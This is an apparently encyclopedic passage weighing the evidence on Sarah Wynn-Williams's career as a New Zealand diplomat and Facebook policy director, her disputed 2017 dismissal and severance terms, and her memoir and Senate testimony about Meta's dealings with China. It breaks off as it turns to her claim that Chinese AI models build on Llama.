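# Sarah Wynn-Williams: New Zealand diplomat, Facebook policy director and whistleblower

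## From New Zealand diplomat to Facebook policy director, 2002–2017

Sarah Wynn-Williams is a New Zealand lawyer and former diplomat who worked in public policy at Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021) from July 2011 until the company dismissed her in August 2017. Her department dealt with governments, lawmakers and regulators on the company's behalf. In March 2025 she published a memoir of those years, *Careless People*, and a month later she testified to a US Senate subcommittee about Meta's dealings with China.

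Much of what Wynn-Williams says concerns meetings, emails and decisions that few outsiders saw. Her career helps show what she was in a position to know. It also helps show how much of the blame she shares, which depends partly on whether she could have changed those decisions.

Nearly everyone who has described Wynn-Williams's career had an interest in how it was portrayed. Official biographies flatter their subjects, a memoirist gains by having been close to power, and Meta is the opposing party in her lawsuit. The fullest account of her job is Wynn-Williams's *Complaint* (2026), which opened that lawsuit in a federal court in California in June 2026. It gives precise dates and reporting lines, but it is one party's list of allegations, drafted by lawyers to win the case.

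### Law and diplomacy

Wynn-Williams grew up in Christchurch. The dates of her early career come mainly from the World Economic Forum's *Sarah Wynn-Williams*, an undated biography that was probably written while she worked at Facebook, since it describes her as a current director there. She earned a BA in political science, international relations and diplomacy at the University of Canterbury and a Master of Laws at Victoria University. She then practised at a law firm in Sydney and was seconded to the attorney general's office of Niue, a small Pacific island state, where she worked on counter-terrorism and human rights.

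From 2002 to 2007 she was a policy adviser in the New Zealand government, working on the environment, sustainability, security and treaty ratification. She also worked on international security, law and human rights at the UN General Assembly, and lectured in law at Victoria University. From 2007 to 2011 she was at New Zealand's embassy in Washington, where she ran the office for political affairs and government relations.

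The World Economic Forum biography also lists her as head of the charity Oxfam International's relations with the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, "most recently" before Facebook. If the embassy dates are right, she could have held that job for only a few months in 2011, unless the two posts overlapped. Harper's Bazaar India's *'Careless People' is the final girl-boss memoir* (2025) has a similar inconsistency, describing her in 2009 as a diplomat at the United Nations who lives in Washington. These discrepancies are minor, but they show how loosely people have told this part of her life.

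Descriptions of her rank also differ. Her lawyers call her "an accomplished diplomat" in the complaint, while a reviewer for Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, calls her a junior one. Both could be fair, since she ran a section of a small country's embassy at around thirty.

### "Chief Negotiator for the United Nations"

The World Economic Forum biography claims a much larger role for her, stating that while she worked for the New Zealand government she "was asked to serve as the Chief Negotiator for the United Nations" in talks about liability under biosafety rules.

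The negotiation did take place, under the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a treaty on international trade in living modified organisms, which include all genetically modified ones. The treaty took effect for New Zealand on 25 May 2005, according to a ministerial statement carried in Scoop's *Cartagena Protocol comes into force on Wednesday* (2005). It did not settle who should pay if such an organism caused harm after crossing a border. Article 27 only required member governments to set up a process for working out rules.

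The governments had to decide whether it counted as damage if pollen from legally imported genetically modified maize spoiled an organic farmer's crop. They also had to decide whether the rules should cover harm from later use or only harm in transit, who would be liable and up to what limit, and what insurance would cover the payments.

New Zealand was among the more reluctant governments. Negotiators had five options for the form of an agreement, from a binding treaty to a non-binding text, and New Zealand's foreign ministry had a sixth added, which was to have no instrument at all. This account comes from a statement in Scoop's *NZ Stance on GM Liability Provokes Laughter*, and a campaign network gives the same account in Third World Network's *Questions asked in New Zealand Parliament on government's stance at MOP 2* (2005). The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 20–24 February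 2006* (2006), a more neutral record, reports that New Zealand and Australia asked whether existing liability law was really less likely to work for modified organisms than for anything else. Whoever spoke for New Zealand there was making a sceptical case on instructions from Wellington.

The official papers do not settle whether Wynn-Williams took part in the talks on liability and redress, but they show that she did not chair them. According to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Report of the Technical Group of Experts on Liability and Redress* (2005), the experts who met in Montreal in October 2004 elected René Lefeber of the Netherlands and Jimena Nieto Carrasco of Colombia as co-chairs. New Zealand attended and spoke, but the report lists attendance by country, without names. Lefeber and Nieto were still co-chairs in February 2006 and in October 2007, as the Earth Negotiations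 Bulletin's *Summary report, 22–26 October 2007* (2007) confirms.

The closest thing to a record of Wynn-Williams at the treaty talks is a leaked cable from the US embassy in Wellington, WikiLeaks' *06WELLINGTON125* (2006), about the March 2006 meeting of all the treaty's members in Brazil. Alan Cook, director of the foreign ministry's environment division, was to lead New Zealand's delegation, and Wynn-Williams, from the same division, was to be a member. Another official, Jane Coombs, had led earlier delegations. Also in March, a campaign group opposed to genetic engineering asked in GM Watch's *Africans not funded for key biosafety talks* (2006) whether Coombs and Wynn-Williams were New Zealand's delegates, and accused the country's negotiators of sabotaging the protocol for the Americans.

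She was evidently working on the treaty in her mid-twenties, below the head of delegation. She may still have led for New Zealand on the narrower subject of liability, which had its own working group. The words "for the United Nations" are much harder to believe. Governments negotiated with one another, and nobody negotiated on the UN's behalf. A UN secretariat convened the meetings and introduced papers, and the co-chairs drafted the working text. Most likely, the biography describes a national job at a UN meeting as a job for the UN. It is also possible that she was asked to take on a role but never did, since "was asked to serve" does not necessarily mean that she served.

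### The "Facebook diplomat"

The only account of how she got to Facebook is her own, given in the memoir and again in the complaint. By 2009, she says, she had concluded that Facebook would change how societies deal with politics, and that governments would fight to control what people said on it. In late 2010 she proposed a job for herself to Marne Levine, who ran the company's public policy. Levine turned down the idea of a "Facebook diplomat", saying the company had neither the time nor the resources.

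The Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings across the Middle East and North Africa, began weeks later. Protesters were organising on Facebook, reporters wanted to know what its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, thought about the uprisings, and the company had nothing prepared. Levine called back. Wynn-Williams kept pitching for some months and gave Levine advice, including on how Facebook's response to the uprisings would affect its prospects in China, which later became the subject of her gravest accusations against the company. By her own account, the Chinese market was part of her case for being hired.

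Facebook hired her in late spring 2011, and she started on 5 July as Manager of Global Public Policy. By her account, the company was then working out from scratch how to deal with governments. The memoir, as quoted in a reader's post about *Careless People* on the book site Bookrastinating, describes her as "one of the people advising the company's top leaders", meaning Zuckerberg and the chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg. This modest description fits the rest of the record better than most of what others have written about her.

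### Manager, director, "head"

According to the complaint, she started as Manager of Global Public Policy and later became Director of Global Public Policy, but it gives no date for the change. Her World Economic Forum biography calls her "a Director of Public Policy", which implies there were others, and lists her focus as Latin America, Canada and the Asia-Pacific region. By early 2017 her teams were described as covering Latin America and Asia-Pacific, with no mention of Canada.

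According to the complaint, one member of the Latin America team had reported to her for two years by February 2017. This suggests that she was managing staff in the region from about the start of 2015, whatever her official title was.

She first reported to Levine, who left in late 2014 to become chief operating officer of Instagram, which Facebook owned. Joel Kaplan then took over as vice president of public policy and became Wynn-Williams's direct supervisor. In January 2017 Kaplan also put her in temporary charge of China policy, which she says he insisted on. The assignment gave her a direct view of the company's plans for China during about the last seven months of her six years there.

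This reporting line contradicts the grander titles some outlets have given her. Harper's Bazaar India calls her "head of global public policy for Meta", and others have used similar phrases, but Levine and then Kaplan held that job. Other writers understate her role. Davis (2025), in *‘Careless People’*, a review for the South African paper Daily Maverick, calls her Facebook's global public policy manager for the whole period from 2011 to 2017, but that was only her first title there. An accurate description is "a director of public policy, responsible for two or three regions".

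### Myanmar

Myanmar is the best case for judging what a regional director could get done. The country was in Wynn-Williams's region, the harm there was severe, and she gives an account, with dates, of her attempts to address it.

Facebook spread through Myanmar from 2013. Local telephone companies preloaded its app on their handsets, and for many people Facebook and the internet became much the same thing. In 2014, according to the complaint, a post making false claims about Muslims spread quickly and led to riots, raids on Muslim-owned shops and death. Facebook's moderators had no Burmese speaker available to tell them whether the post broke the rules, so they left it up.

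Besides lacking a translator, Facebook had not published its rules in Burmese, so users could not know what it allowed. Its code did not handle Burmese script properly, so people inside Myanmar could read the posts but anyone outside, including moderators, saw jumbled characters. Many users also reached Facebook through unofficial apps that had no way to report a post. Facebook could have fixed each of these problems, but only by assigning people to work on them.

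Wynn-Williams says that she tried to hire someone to deal with all this through the 2015 election and the hate speech of 2016. In May 2017, after more than two years of effort by the complaint's account, Kaplan told her "it's time to move on and get over it" and not to raise the matter again. Three months later, within days of her dismissal, Myanmar's army began its campaign against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. Her lawyers say that more than 10,000 people died and more than 700,000 were driven out of the country. They also allege that the army had at least 700 people spreading hatred and false stories on Facebook, and they cite a 2018 UN report that devoted twenty pages to the company's role.

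If her account is right, a director responsible for the region could not fill one post in two years to deal with a problem that had already led to deaths. She could argue about the danger, but more senior people controlled the spending and another team handled moderation. One hire would probably not have stopped an army's propaganda effort, and she does not claim that it would have, but a Burmese speaker with some standing inside the company might have got the rules translated and the worst posts taken down sooner.

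The evidence for the refusal is weak because it rests on her word. Meta has issued a sweeping denial: in a post of 10 March 2025, its spokesman, Andy Stone, called her book "a mix of old claims and false accusations about our executives". Her lawyers reproduce that post in the same complaint that says Meta "does not—and cannot—deny the accuracy" of her reports on Myanmar and other harms. Stone's statement does not address the hiring dispute, and a specific answer from Meta, such as the recruitment records for the job, would be far more useful.

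### How much authority she had

In the complaint, Wynn-Williams says that by early 2017 she was only "the nominal leader" of her two regional teams. She could not create positions or set her budget without asking Kaplan, who at least once had to ask other executives himself. She alleges that during 2017 Kaplan took the Latin America team from her, told her he would eventually take the Asia-Pacific team too, and excluded her from hiring for positions including those for Thailand, Indonesia and Southeast Asia.

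Reviewers have tended to give her a larger role. Kirkus Reviews' *Careless People* describes her work as "an ambassadorial job of sorts". 404 Media's *Careless People Is the Book About Facebook I've Wanted for a Decade* places her in many of the rooms where the big decisions were made. Lawfare distinguishes her from earlier Facebook whistleblowers by her sustained personal contact with Zuckerberg. Her own lawyers also enlarge her role to some extent. On the second page of the complaint, long before the phrase "nominal leader" appears, they write that she helped build Facebook's global policy function and saw inside Zuckerberg's inner circle.

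These descriptions conflict less than they seem to. The reviewers are impressed by her unusual access, which a witness needs, while the passages about the nominal leader concern authority. An adviser can travel with the chief executive and still need approval to hire anyone.

Still, her lawyers have a legal reason to play down that authority. They argue, among other things, that the promise she signed on leaving, not to criticise the company, breaks the National Labor Relations Act, the main US law protecting employees who act together over their working conditions. The Act does not protect supervisors, so this argument would probably fail if she really ran her teams. It defines supervisors as people with authority to hire, direct, discipline or dismiss others, or effectively to recommend such steps, where using that authority takes "independent judgment". The complaint states three times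 that she lacked "independent judgment": about hiring, about budgets, and in the labour-law claim itself.

Wynn-Williams's motive to understate her authority does not prove that she did so, but other passages in the complaint help clarify how much she had. She had direct reports and could approve their expenses until early 2017. Kaplan allegedly stripped her of "any remaining authority she had over hiring and supervising staff", which implies that she still had some. The labour-law claim concerns her position when Facebook offered her the agreement in 2017, after this alleged change. She had to ask for new posts and money, but this proves little because most middle managers in large companies have to do the same. The fairest reading is that she was a real if limited manager of regional teams until early 2017 and had less authority after that, so "nominal" may describe her last months but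 not the years before.

### Diya's criticism

Her former colleagues' main objection concerns the same point. Sabhanaz Rashid Diya, the company's former head of public policy for Bangladesh, reviewed the memoir for the news site Rest of World on 26 March 2025. Diya called it courageous but wrote that it passes over how Wynn-Williams, like others at headquarters, was herself indifferent when policymakers, civil society groups and the company's own teams outside the United States warned of serious harm. The Australian Book Review reports similar criticism from other former employees, who see her part in the company's international dealings as morally ambiguous.

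Katie Harbath, another former Facebook employee, wanted Wynn-Williams to acknowledge the contributions of her peers, according to a review by Tom MacWright quoted in Read Write Respond's blog post *Careless People* (2025). The Read Write Respond blogger suspected that Wynn-Williams was trying to get on the right side of history, since few employees fly around with Sandberg and Zuckerberg.

MacWright replies on Wynn-Williams's behalf that Diya accuses her of complicity, which "is something the author never denies". The memoir partly supports this, since Wynn-Williams writes that she "watched hopelessly" as the company courted authoritarian governments. But Diya accuses her of indifference, which is different from helplessness, since someone who watches hopelessly has at least taken in the warning.

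Wynn-Williams has had little room to respond. Two weeks before the review appeared, an arbitrator barred her from criticising Meta, and it is hard to see how she could defend her conduct there without doing so. Her closest thing to a response is the Myanmar passage of the complaint, which, if true, is strong evidence that she was not indifferent to that country. It does not cover the rest of Asia-Pacific or any of Latin America. Diya cannot have watched Wynn-Williams ignore anyone, because they did not work at the company at the same time. The messages that staff abroad sent to headquarters between 2011 and 2017, and Wynn-Williams's replies, would be much better evidence than either woman's account.

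## Her dismissal in August 2017: poor performance or retaliation?

Facebook dismissed Wynn-Williams on 24 August 2017. She says it did so because it had been investigating her manager, Kaplan, over his treatment of her. In Stone's post of 10 March 2025, Meta said that Facebook fired her for "poor performance and toxic behavior" and that an investigation at the time found her allegations "misleading and unfounded". Kaplan and Meta reject the claim of retaliation, according to The Next Web's *Sarah Wynn-Williams sues Meta over efforts to keep her quiet* (2026).

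Retaliation means punishing an employee for reporting misconduct or for helping an inquiry into it. Whether Facebook retaliated depends on why it dismissed her, not on whether her harassment allegations were true. Even if Kaplan harassed her, Facebook could have dismissed her for bad work. It could also have dismissed her to punish her for making the allegations, even if they were not upheld.

### The sequence of events

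These dates come from Wynn-Williams's complaint.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2016 | She receives the highest rating open to her in that cycle and a discretionary share grant at the top of the range |
| March 2016 | She begins maternity leave; complications in childbirth put her in a coma for several days |
| Late August 2016 | She returns to work, and soon afterwards company investigators ask her about Kaplan |
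| January 2017 | Kaplan's assistant tells her that Facebook is looking into his conduct |
| February 2017 | Kaplan rates her "Meets Most Expectations", her lowest rating in six years |
| Early May 2017 | Human resources mediates a conversation between her and Kaplan |
| June 2017 | Facebook refuses her a transfer |
| 28 July 2017 | Facebook tells her that it has cleared Kaplan |
| 24 August 2017 | Facebook dismisses her |
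| 7 September 2017 | She signs the severance agreement |

The argument for retaliation has four premises: she had a good record, Kaplan knew or believed that she had complained about him, the company then treated her badly, and it had no adequate other reason to dismiss her.

### Her record

The February 2016 review is strong evidence for her, if the complaint describes it correctly. Kaplan had managed her for over a year by then, so he presumably gave or at least approved the rating.

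Heidi Swartz, Meta's head employment lawyer, gave the company's answer in an open letter of 13 May 2025. As quoted in the complaint, she wrote that Wynn-Williams made her allegations only after learning that her "ongoing and well-documented performance issues could no longer be ignored". Both accounts could be true if the performance problems began after February 2016. But Wynn-Williams was on leave until late August, which left about six months for them to arise before Kaplan marked her down.

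Wynn-Williams says that when she asked Kaplan for examples, he cited her unresponsiveness during her leave. She had spent part of it unconscious or in hospital, and her lawyers say that calendar entries and messages show she attended more than forty work meetings during the rest. If that was his main example, it was a very bad one. But hers is the only account of the exchange, and Kaplan also called her "aggressive", "selfish" and "difficult to work with", criticisms a manager could make of someone who had never taken leave. The written reviews for 2016 and 2017 would settle most of this.

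### Whether she complained, and whether Kaplan knew

By her own account, Wynn-Williams spent months trying not to complain, which is awkward for her case. In autumn 2016 company investigators interviewed her about Facebook's compliance with the US law against bribing foreign officials, and her dealings with Kaplan came up. The investigators asked whether she wanted them to look into him, and she said no, fearing that he and the company would retaliate. Swartz later let her choose between taking part in an investigation and having a mediated conversation with Kaplan, and she chose the conversation.

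Her law firm, Selendy Gay, nonetheless describes the dismissal as retaliation "for her complaints of sexual harassment" in *Meta Sued Over Surveillance and Gag Order Silencing Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams* (2026). MacLellan's *Book fight* (2025) also reported her claim that managers ignored her complaints about Kaplan. The two versions are consistent only if "complaint" includes telling investigators or a company lawyer what happened while asking them to take it no further, which seems a fair use of the word. In any case, a manager can punish someone for a complaint he wrongly thinks she made, and Wynn-Williams says Kaplan told her in May 2017 that he believed she had caused the investigation. Human resources ran that meeting, so there should be a witness.

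According to Swartz's letter, the allegations came after the warnings about performance. Wynn-Williams's account partly supports this, since her meeting with Swartz seems to have followed the February review. But the interview with the investigators came months before that review. Their notes are probably the most useful document either side could produce.

The evidence that she had something to complain about is better. Charles Grassley, the Republican chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg on the same day as Swartz's letter. The complaint cites Grassley's letter as its source for three emails Kaplan sent her. One was a crude sexual joke about the US citizenship test she was about to take. In another, Kaplan asked "Who is your sugar daddy?" after he had got approval for a new post on her team. In the third, he promised to buy her "something nice" if she spent her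 work budget "responsibly".

Swartz called Kaplan's personal conduct "above reproach", which is hard to defend given that he sent these emails to a subordinate. Wynn-Williams's lawyers also exaggerate the emails slightly. They write in their opening summary that Kaplan "called himself her 'sugar daddy'" and offered the present "if she did what he wanted", but neither is quite what he wrote.

Meta also replies that she behaved the same way. Swartz accused her of being "the instigator" and of "making off-color jokes". Her lawyers concede that she made light of the citizenship joke in her reply, but say that she had to put up with such remarks to keep working there. Her more serious allegations, of unwanted physical contact at a work event and intrusive questions about her body while she was recovering, rest mainly on her word. According to the complaint, a colleague confirmed hearing one of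 Kaplan's remarks at that event.

Other colleagues' accounts give her less support. One who sat next to her for 18 months in the New York office told KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, that Wynn-Williams had never mentioned any of this, although the two often gossiped about other things. This evidence is weak, because Wynn-Williams says she deliberately kept quiet after another employee warned her not to discuss the incident at the work event. Meta also referred CNN to posts by current and former employees who dispute the book's account, according to a CNN report carried by ABC 17 News.

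### The rating, the transfer and the dismissal

Wynn-Williams says Kaplan's assistant told her in January 2017 that Kaplan "values loyalty" and that she should not cooperate if the investigators called. The poor rating came the next month, and Kaplan then began taking away her staff.

In June she asked for a transfer so that she would no longer report to Kaplan. By her account, Javier Olivan's growth team was ready to give her a senior job. Human resources replied that the February rating made her ineligible, and other executives objected that the job might overlap with the work of Kaplan's department. Swartz and human resources refused to make an exception, which Wynn-Williams describes as routine. Meta could say that it was applying its ordinary rule, but a rating given by the man under investigation kept her working for him, and a careful employer would have seen the problem. Her lawyers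 allege only "on information and belief" that Kaplan influenced the refusal, which means they think it is true but cannot yet show it.

Kaplan's decision to put her in charge of China policy that January fits neither explanation well. A manager who thought her work was poor, or who was already trying to push her out, would hardly have chosen her for something that mattered so much to Zuckerberg.

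The timing of the dismissal also has two explanations. When Facebook told her on 28 July that it had cleared Kaplan, she was still collecting documents and names of witnesses. She asked Swartz that day whether to send them, and Swartz said yes, the investigators would still consider them. Twenty-seven days later she arrived for a performance review and found Swartz there to dismiss her. Facebook took her laptop and had a guard escort her out. A company that wanted to get rid of an accuser might act before her evidence arrived, but one with a real case against a poor performer would also have waited for the investigation to end, to avoid appearing to retaliate.

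Swartz agrees that Wynn-Williams never handed over the material, but says this was because she "did not want to prompt an investigation into her own behavior". Nearly four weeks is a long time to hold back such important papers, and Wynn-Williams's only explanation is that she was still gathering them.

### Facebook's stated reasons

Meta has given the public very little evidence for its account. Its support for the claim of "toxic behavior" is Swartz's statement that many current and former employees had come forward with concerns about her. The only examples in the passages quoted in the complaint are the jokes.

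Stone's claim that the investigation found Wynn-Williams had made misleading allegations goes further than the message she says she received, which cleared Kaplan of misconduct. Such a finding would concern her honesty, and the investigators' report would show whether they made it. The clearance carries limited weight because they reached it without her documents. Kaplan's emails were presumably on Facebook's servers, and the investigators either did not find them or read them and saw no misconduct.

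No court has decided why Facebook dismissed her. The arbitrator's interim award of March 2025 concerns what she may say about Meta, and her 2026 lawsuit uses the retaliation claim mainly to argue that she signed the severance agreement under duress. The emails are on record, and Facebook should have documents showing her ratings, the share grant, the refused transfer and the clearance of Kaplan. There is only her account and a general denial on what Kaplan believed and what he said in May. She does not claim to know who decided to fire her.

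On this evidence, Meta's claim that it dismissed her for poor performance looks weak, because the only bad rating anyone has identified came from the man she accused. But this does not prove retaliation. The two had clearly fallen out by the summer of 2017, and Facebook may have sided with the more senior of them without much thought about her work or her allegations.

### The severance agreement

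Two weeks after her dismissal, Wynn-Williams signed a promise not to criticise Facebook as a condition of her severance payment. Some press reports wrongly say she made the promise when she joined the company. Neither side disputes that it was part of her severance. *‘Careless People’ author claims Meta surveilled her for a year* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes a Meta statement that she signed when she "accepted a large severance payment". Her publisher also said the clause was in a severance agreement, according to a report carried by the NZ Herald.

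The non-disparagement clause bars "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments to any person or entity" about the company, its officers, directors and employees, its products, its business or the circumstances of her departure. Read literally, it covers even a private complaint to a friend. A narrow exception allows good-faith opinions and competitive comparisons in her later work, but only if they are not disparaging and do not draw on confidential information.

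Facebook made a similar but narrower promise not to issue "internal or public statements or press releases" that disparage her or criticise her work or departure. Stone's post about her "toxic behavior" looks like a clear breach. Meta might argue that she had already broken the agreement, since her publisher had announced the book five days before the post.

The arbitration clause sends "any and all disputes" about the agreement and "the matters herein released" to the American Arbitration Association, a private body that administers such cases. The word "released" suggests that she also gave up legal claims against Facebook, as departing employees usually do in return for severance pay. That would help explain why no court has examined her dismissal.

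Another term stops her from collecting money from any claim a government agency brings on her behalf. Her lawyers say this would rule out a whistleblower award, the share of a penalty that US regulators can pay to people who report wrongdoing. Grassley (2025) wrote to Zuckerberg about the company's agreements on 14 April, before the letter about Kaplan's emails, and gave him two weeks to answer questions about their terms.

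Meta told a federal judge that she accepted a $780,000 payout, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*. Her lawyers call it "a stabilizing payment" and give no figure when describing the agreement. They say it also let her keep her health insurance, which she needed because she was still being treated for the complications of 2016.

When Facebook dismissed her, Wynn-Williams lost 13,167 unvested shares, which would have become hers only if she had stayed. At Facebook's share price in late August 2017, about $168, they were worth roughly $2.2 million. Her lawyers put their value in June 2026 at about $8 million, which assumes that she would have kept every one. She would have lost these shares whether or not she signed, so they were never part of the exchange. They matter to her claim of duress because losing them left her in greater need of the cash.

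Wynn-Williams says that she had paid over $329,000 of company costs herself, including Zuckerberg's hotel rooms, and that Facebook would let her claim the money back only if she signed. It then repaid $18,369.72 and, she says, refused the remaining $310,953.19, although it had approved the spending in advance. If she is right, Facebook used money it already owed her to induce her to sign, then failed to pay most of it.

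### Disparagement, disclosure and defamation

News reports often call her promise a non-disclosure agreement, and Stone has called her book "defamatory", but non-disclosure, defamation and non-disparagement are separate legal ideas. A non-disclosure clause protects secrets, including flattering ones. Defamation is a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation, so a true statement cannot be defamatory. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism even if it is true and already well known. Companies often use more than one of these clauses. Meta's agreements with staff it laid off in 2022 contained both non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses, according to TechRadar's *Court rules Meta's mass layoff severance agreements were illegal*.

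Wynn-Williams's non-disparagement clause, if enforceable, would bar her from saying that Facebook did too little about hate speech in Myanmar, because that is a critical comment about the company. The clause would apply even though the comment would reveal no secret, since the UN's 2018 report is public, and would not be defamation, since it is a judgement on facts that are already public.

Her lawyers emphasize that Meta calls the book false but has never sued for defamation. In the complaint, they suggest that Meta knows the truth would defeat such a claim. That may be so, but enforcing the contract was easier because Meta can win without proving that anything in the book is false. A company confident of its facts might well have made the same choice.

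## Her disclosures, her memoir and her views on AI

Wynn-Williams stayed in technology policy after Facebook dismissed her. In 2022 she was chief executive of Frontier Technology at the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropic organisation, where her programme dealt with the social effects of AI. Andrew Forrest, the mining billionaire who co-founded Minderoo, was then taking Meta to court over scam advertisements that used his image. Meta could fairly point out that she had worked for someone with his own dispute with the company, though that does not change what Facebook's staff wrote in 2017 or earlier.

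Less is on record about her other AI work. Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025) records that Josh Hawley, the Republican senator who chaired her hearing in April 2025, drew on the back cover of her book to introduce her and said she had continued to work on technology policy, "including artificial intelligence". In the *Complaint*, her lawyers describe her as a policy expert who speaks about AI and digital warfare and depends on public appearances for her living. Her background is in law and government relations, so she is a better witness to what Facebook told Chinese officials than to how Chinese engineers built their models.

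### In what sense she is a whistleblower

Wynn-Williams has reported suspected wrongdoing both to authorities and to the public, but the law protects some of her disclosures much better than others.

In April 2024 she sent a 78-page report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what listed companies tell investors. In March 2025 she filed a complaint with the Justice Department. These two reports make her a whistleblower in the strictest sense. In discussing her severance agreement, the law firm Constantine Cannon points out that companies may not impede people who want to report to the SEC.

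Her memoir came out on 11 March 2025. It is the kind of criticism that her non-disparagement clause covers, and a book sold to the public has no comparable protection. On 9 April she testified under oath before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, which had invited her. She told the senators that she had also filed a shareholder resolution to have Meta's board investigate the company's activities in China.

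Her lawyers say she went to the regulators and Congress before she published. The SEC report did come before the book, and Senator Grassley said at the hearing that she had made allegations to his office, though he gave no date. But she sent the SEC report more than six and a half years after her dismissal. The lawyers explain the delay by saying she came forward after Meta publicly promised to stop forcing harassment claims into arbitration. By 2024 much of the conduct was old in legal terms, since US law generally gives the SEC five years to seek penalties and ten to recover the gains from deliberate fraud.

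Publishers usually need more than eleven months to commission, edit and print a memoir, so she was probably already writing hers when she reported to the SEC. She told the regulator before the book came out, and it could test her claims even if she meant the report partly to support the book.

Outside the law, calling someone a "whistleblower" mostly signals approval. The campaign group Blueprint for Free Speech gave Wynn-Williams its 2025 Asia-Pacific Whistleblowing Prize, as it notes in *Blueprint prize winner fights her gag order in court*. The prize shows that campaigners value her disclosures, but it doesn't establish whether they are accurate.

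### The memoir's main claims

The broadcaster Emily Maitlis interviewed her when *Careless People* came out. *Emily Maitlis's diary* (Maitlis, 2026) highlights the book's allegations that the company targeted vulnerable teenage girls, built censorship tools to win over Beijing and helped Donald Trump's team before the 2016 election. The book also covers Myanmar and her allegations against Kaplan.

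A confidential document that leaked in April 2017 showed, according to her memoir, that Facebook offered advertisers the chance to reach 13-to-17-year-olds when they felt "worthless" or "insecure". She told the Senate that if a 13-year-old girl deleted a selfie, the company told advertisers that it was a good moment to sell her a beauty product. Facebook said in 2017 that it had no tools for targeting people by their emotional state and that nobody had used the research to target advertisements.

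The documents support part of her account. Hawley read out an internal chat in which employees discussed research into the emotional state of young mothers, and one of them acknowledged "a level of behavioral targeting". This could mean targeting by mood or ordinary advertising based on what people click on. Wynn-Williams (2025) later answered written questions from Senator Cory Booker in *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams*. She cited a patent application for inferring personality traits from people's posts and messages, though companies patent many things they never build. Nobody read out a document about deleted selfies at the hearing, so that detail rests on her word.

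### What she told the Senate about China

Wynn-Williams's testimony carries some weight because she gave it under oath, and lying to Congress is a crime. But the format of the hearing makes it somewhat weaker evidence. No senator challenged her, Meta had no chance to question her, and many of her answers were a single word agreeing with a senator's long description. Hawley displayed internal documents with the names blacked out and read short passages from them, often without dates. Wynn-Williams also said she had worked at Facebook for "nearly seven years", when it was just over six.

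She ran China policy only from January to August 2017, while the events she described began in 2014. She could have learned about the earlier years from documents, colleagues and her work on the rest of Asia, but she did not always make clear which.

Wynn-Williams testified that Facebook built censorship tools for China and that Chinese officials tested them and asked for changes, such as better image filtering. Any post with more than 10,000 views would go automatically to a "chief editor", who could also switch off the whole service in a region such as Xinjiang or on a sensitive anniversary. Hawley read an internal chat about a "phase zero", in which Facebook would block whatever China was already blocking. One employee called this a "good way to build trust".

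That is good evidence that engineers planned such a system and at least meant to test it. Her evidence that Facebook used it is less clear. She first said the view counters were "not just installed but activated" in Hong Kong and Taiwan. Minutes later, when asked how far the chief editor's powers reached, she said her understanding was that the company "planned to cover" both places. Both statements may be true, because a counter can run without anyone censoring a post. But the difference matters a lot to people in Taiwan, and nobody asked her to explain it.

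In her opening statement, she said executives "decided" to give the Chinese Communist Party access to user data, including Americans' data. The documentary evidence for this is strong in the case of Chinese users. According to an internal update, Facebook would let the Chinese government see their data, including data from Hong Kong, in return for permission to operate in China.

Facebook considered placing servers in China to speed up the service. Wynn-Williams said the servers could not separate Chinese users' data from that of Americans they exchanged messages with. Asked whether Beijing could then have read the American data, she answered "potentially, yes". She also described a security engineer who objected to this in writing and added that Zuckerberg's red line was different. None of this amounts to a transfer of data. Facebook never got permission to launch in China, and Wynn-Williams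 said China has no access to Americans' data through the cable the company built, which she credits to Congress.

Facebook blocked the profile of Guo Wengui, a Chinese businessman and critic of the Communist Party living in the United States, in April 2017 and made the ban permanent in September. Hawley read notes of a conversation in which a Chinese official asked the company to deal with Guo's page. The notes then listed options, from doing nothing to doing "more than expected". Wynn-Williams was in charge of China policy at the time, so she was better placed to know about this than about anything else in her testimony. No senator asked what she did about the request. She had left by the time the ban became permanent.

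**Briefings on technology.** Wynn-Williams said Facebook began briefing Chinese officials in 2015 on subjects including facial recognition, photo tagging, data centres and AI. She said the company offered, in a document setting out its "value proposition", to help China stop relying on American firms such as Cisco and IBM. She promised to supply the document, but nobody showed it at the hearing. She gave almost no detail about the AI briefings. When Hawley asked whether they were regular or a one-off, she replied that this was "a great area of investigation for your committee".

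**False statements to Congress.** One of her two main examples is from late 2017, when Senator Marco Rubio asked Facebook's general counsel, Colin Stretch, whether the Chinese government had put any pressure on the company to block Guo's account. Stretch said it had not, and that Facebook had reviewed a report on the account through its regular procedures. If the notes are authentic, the denial was false, even if the account had also broken Facebook's rules. It was a lie only if Stretch knew about the request, and the passages read out don't show whether he did.

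The other example is Zuckerberg's 2018 answer that Facebook was "not in a position to know exactly" how China would apply its laws on content. Wynn-Williams called this inaccurate, because the company had been talking to the party for four years and had made hundreds of decisions. The word "exactly" makes the answer easier to defend, and Facebook could not know the final terms of a deal it never got. But senators had asked whether it had built censorship tools, and they could not have learned from this reply that it had worked on any. The answer seems misleading, though it is harder to prove that it was a lie.

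Meta replied that her testimony was "divorced from reality" and full of false claims. It said that Zuckerberg had never hidden the company's interest in China, and that it does not operate its services there today. She called this last claim "another lie", pointing to $18.3 billion in revenue from China and to Oculus, the virtual-reality business, which she said launched there in 2014. Much of this dispute is over what counts as operating services in China. Chinese companies pay Meta to advertise to customers abroad, so China can be its second-largest market even though people there cannot openly use Facebook or Instagram. Meta's wording is defensible for its social networks, but it suggests a much smaller connection with China than the company has. Meta's response also does not address the chat, the data proposal or the notes on Guo.

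### Did Meta help China build DeepSeek?

In her answers to Booker, Wynn-Williams made her most ambitious claim about AI, that Meta had "kneecapped" the United States in its AI race with China. She argued that Meta had spent years teaching Chinese officials about AI and data centres, and that two leading Chinese models, DeepSeek's and Alibaba's Qwen 3, are "built on" Llama, Meta's open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. At the hearing, she had earlier drawn a "straight line" from the 2015 briefings to China's military use of Llama.

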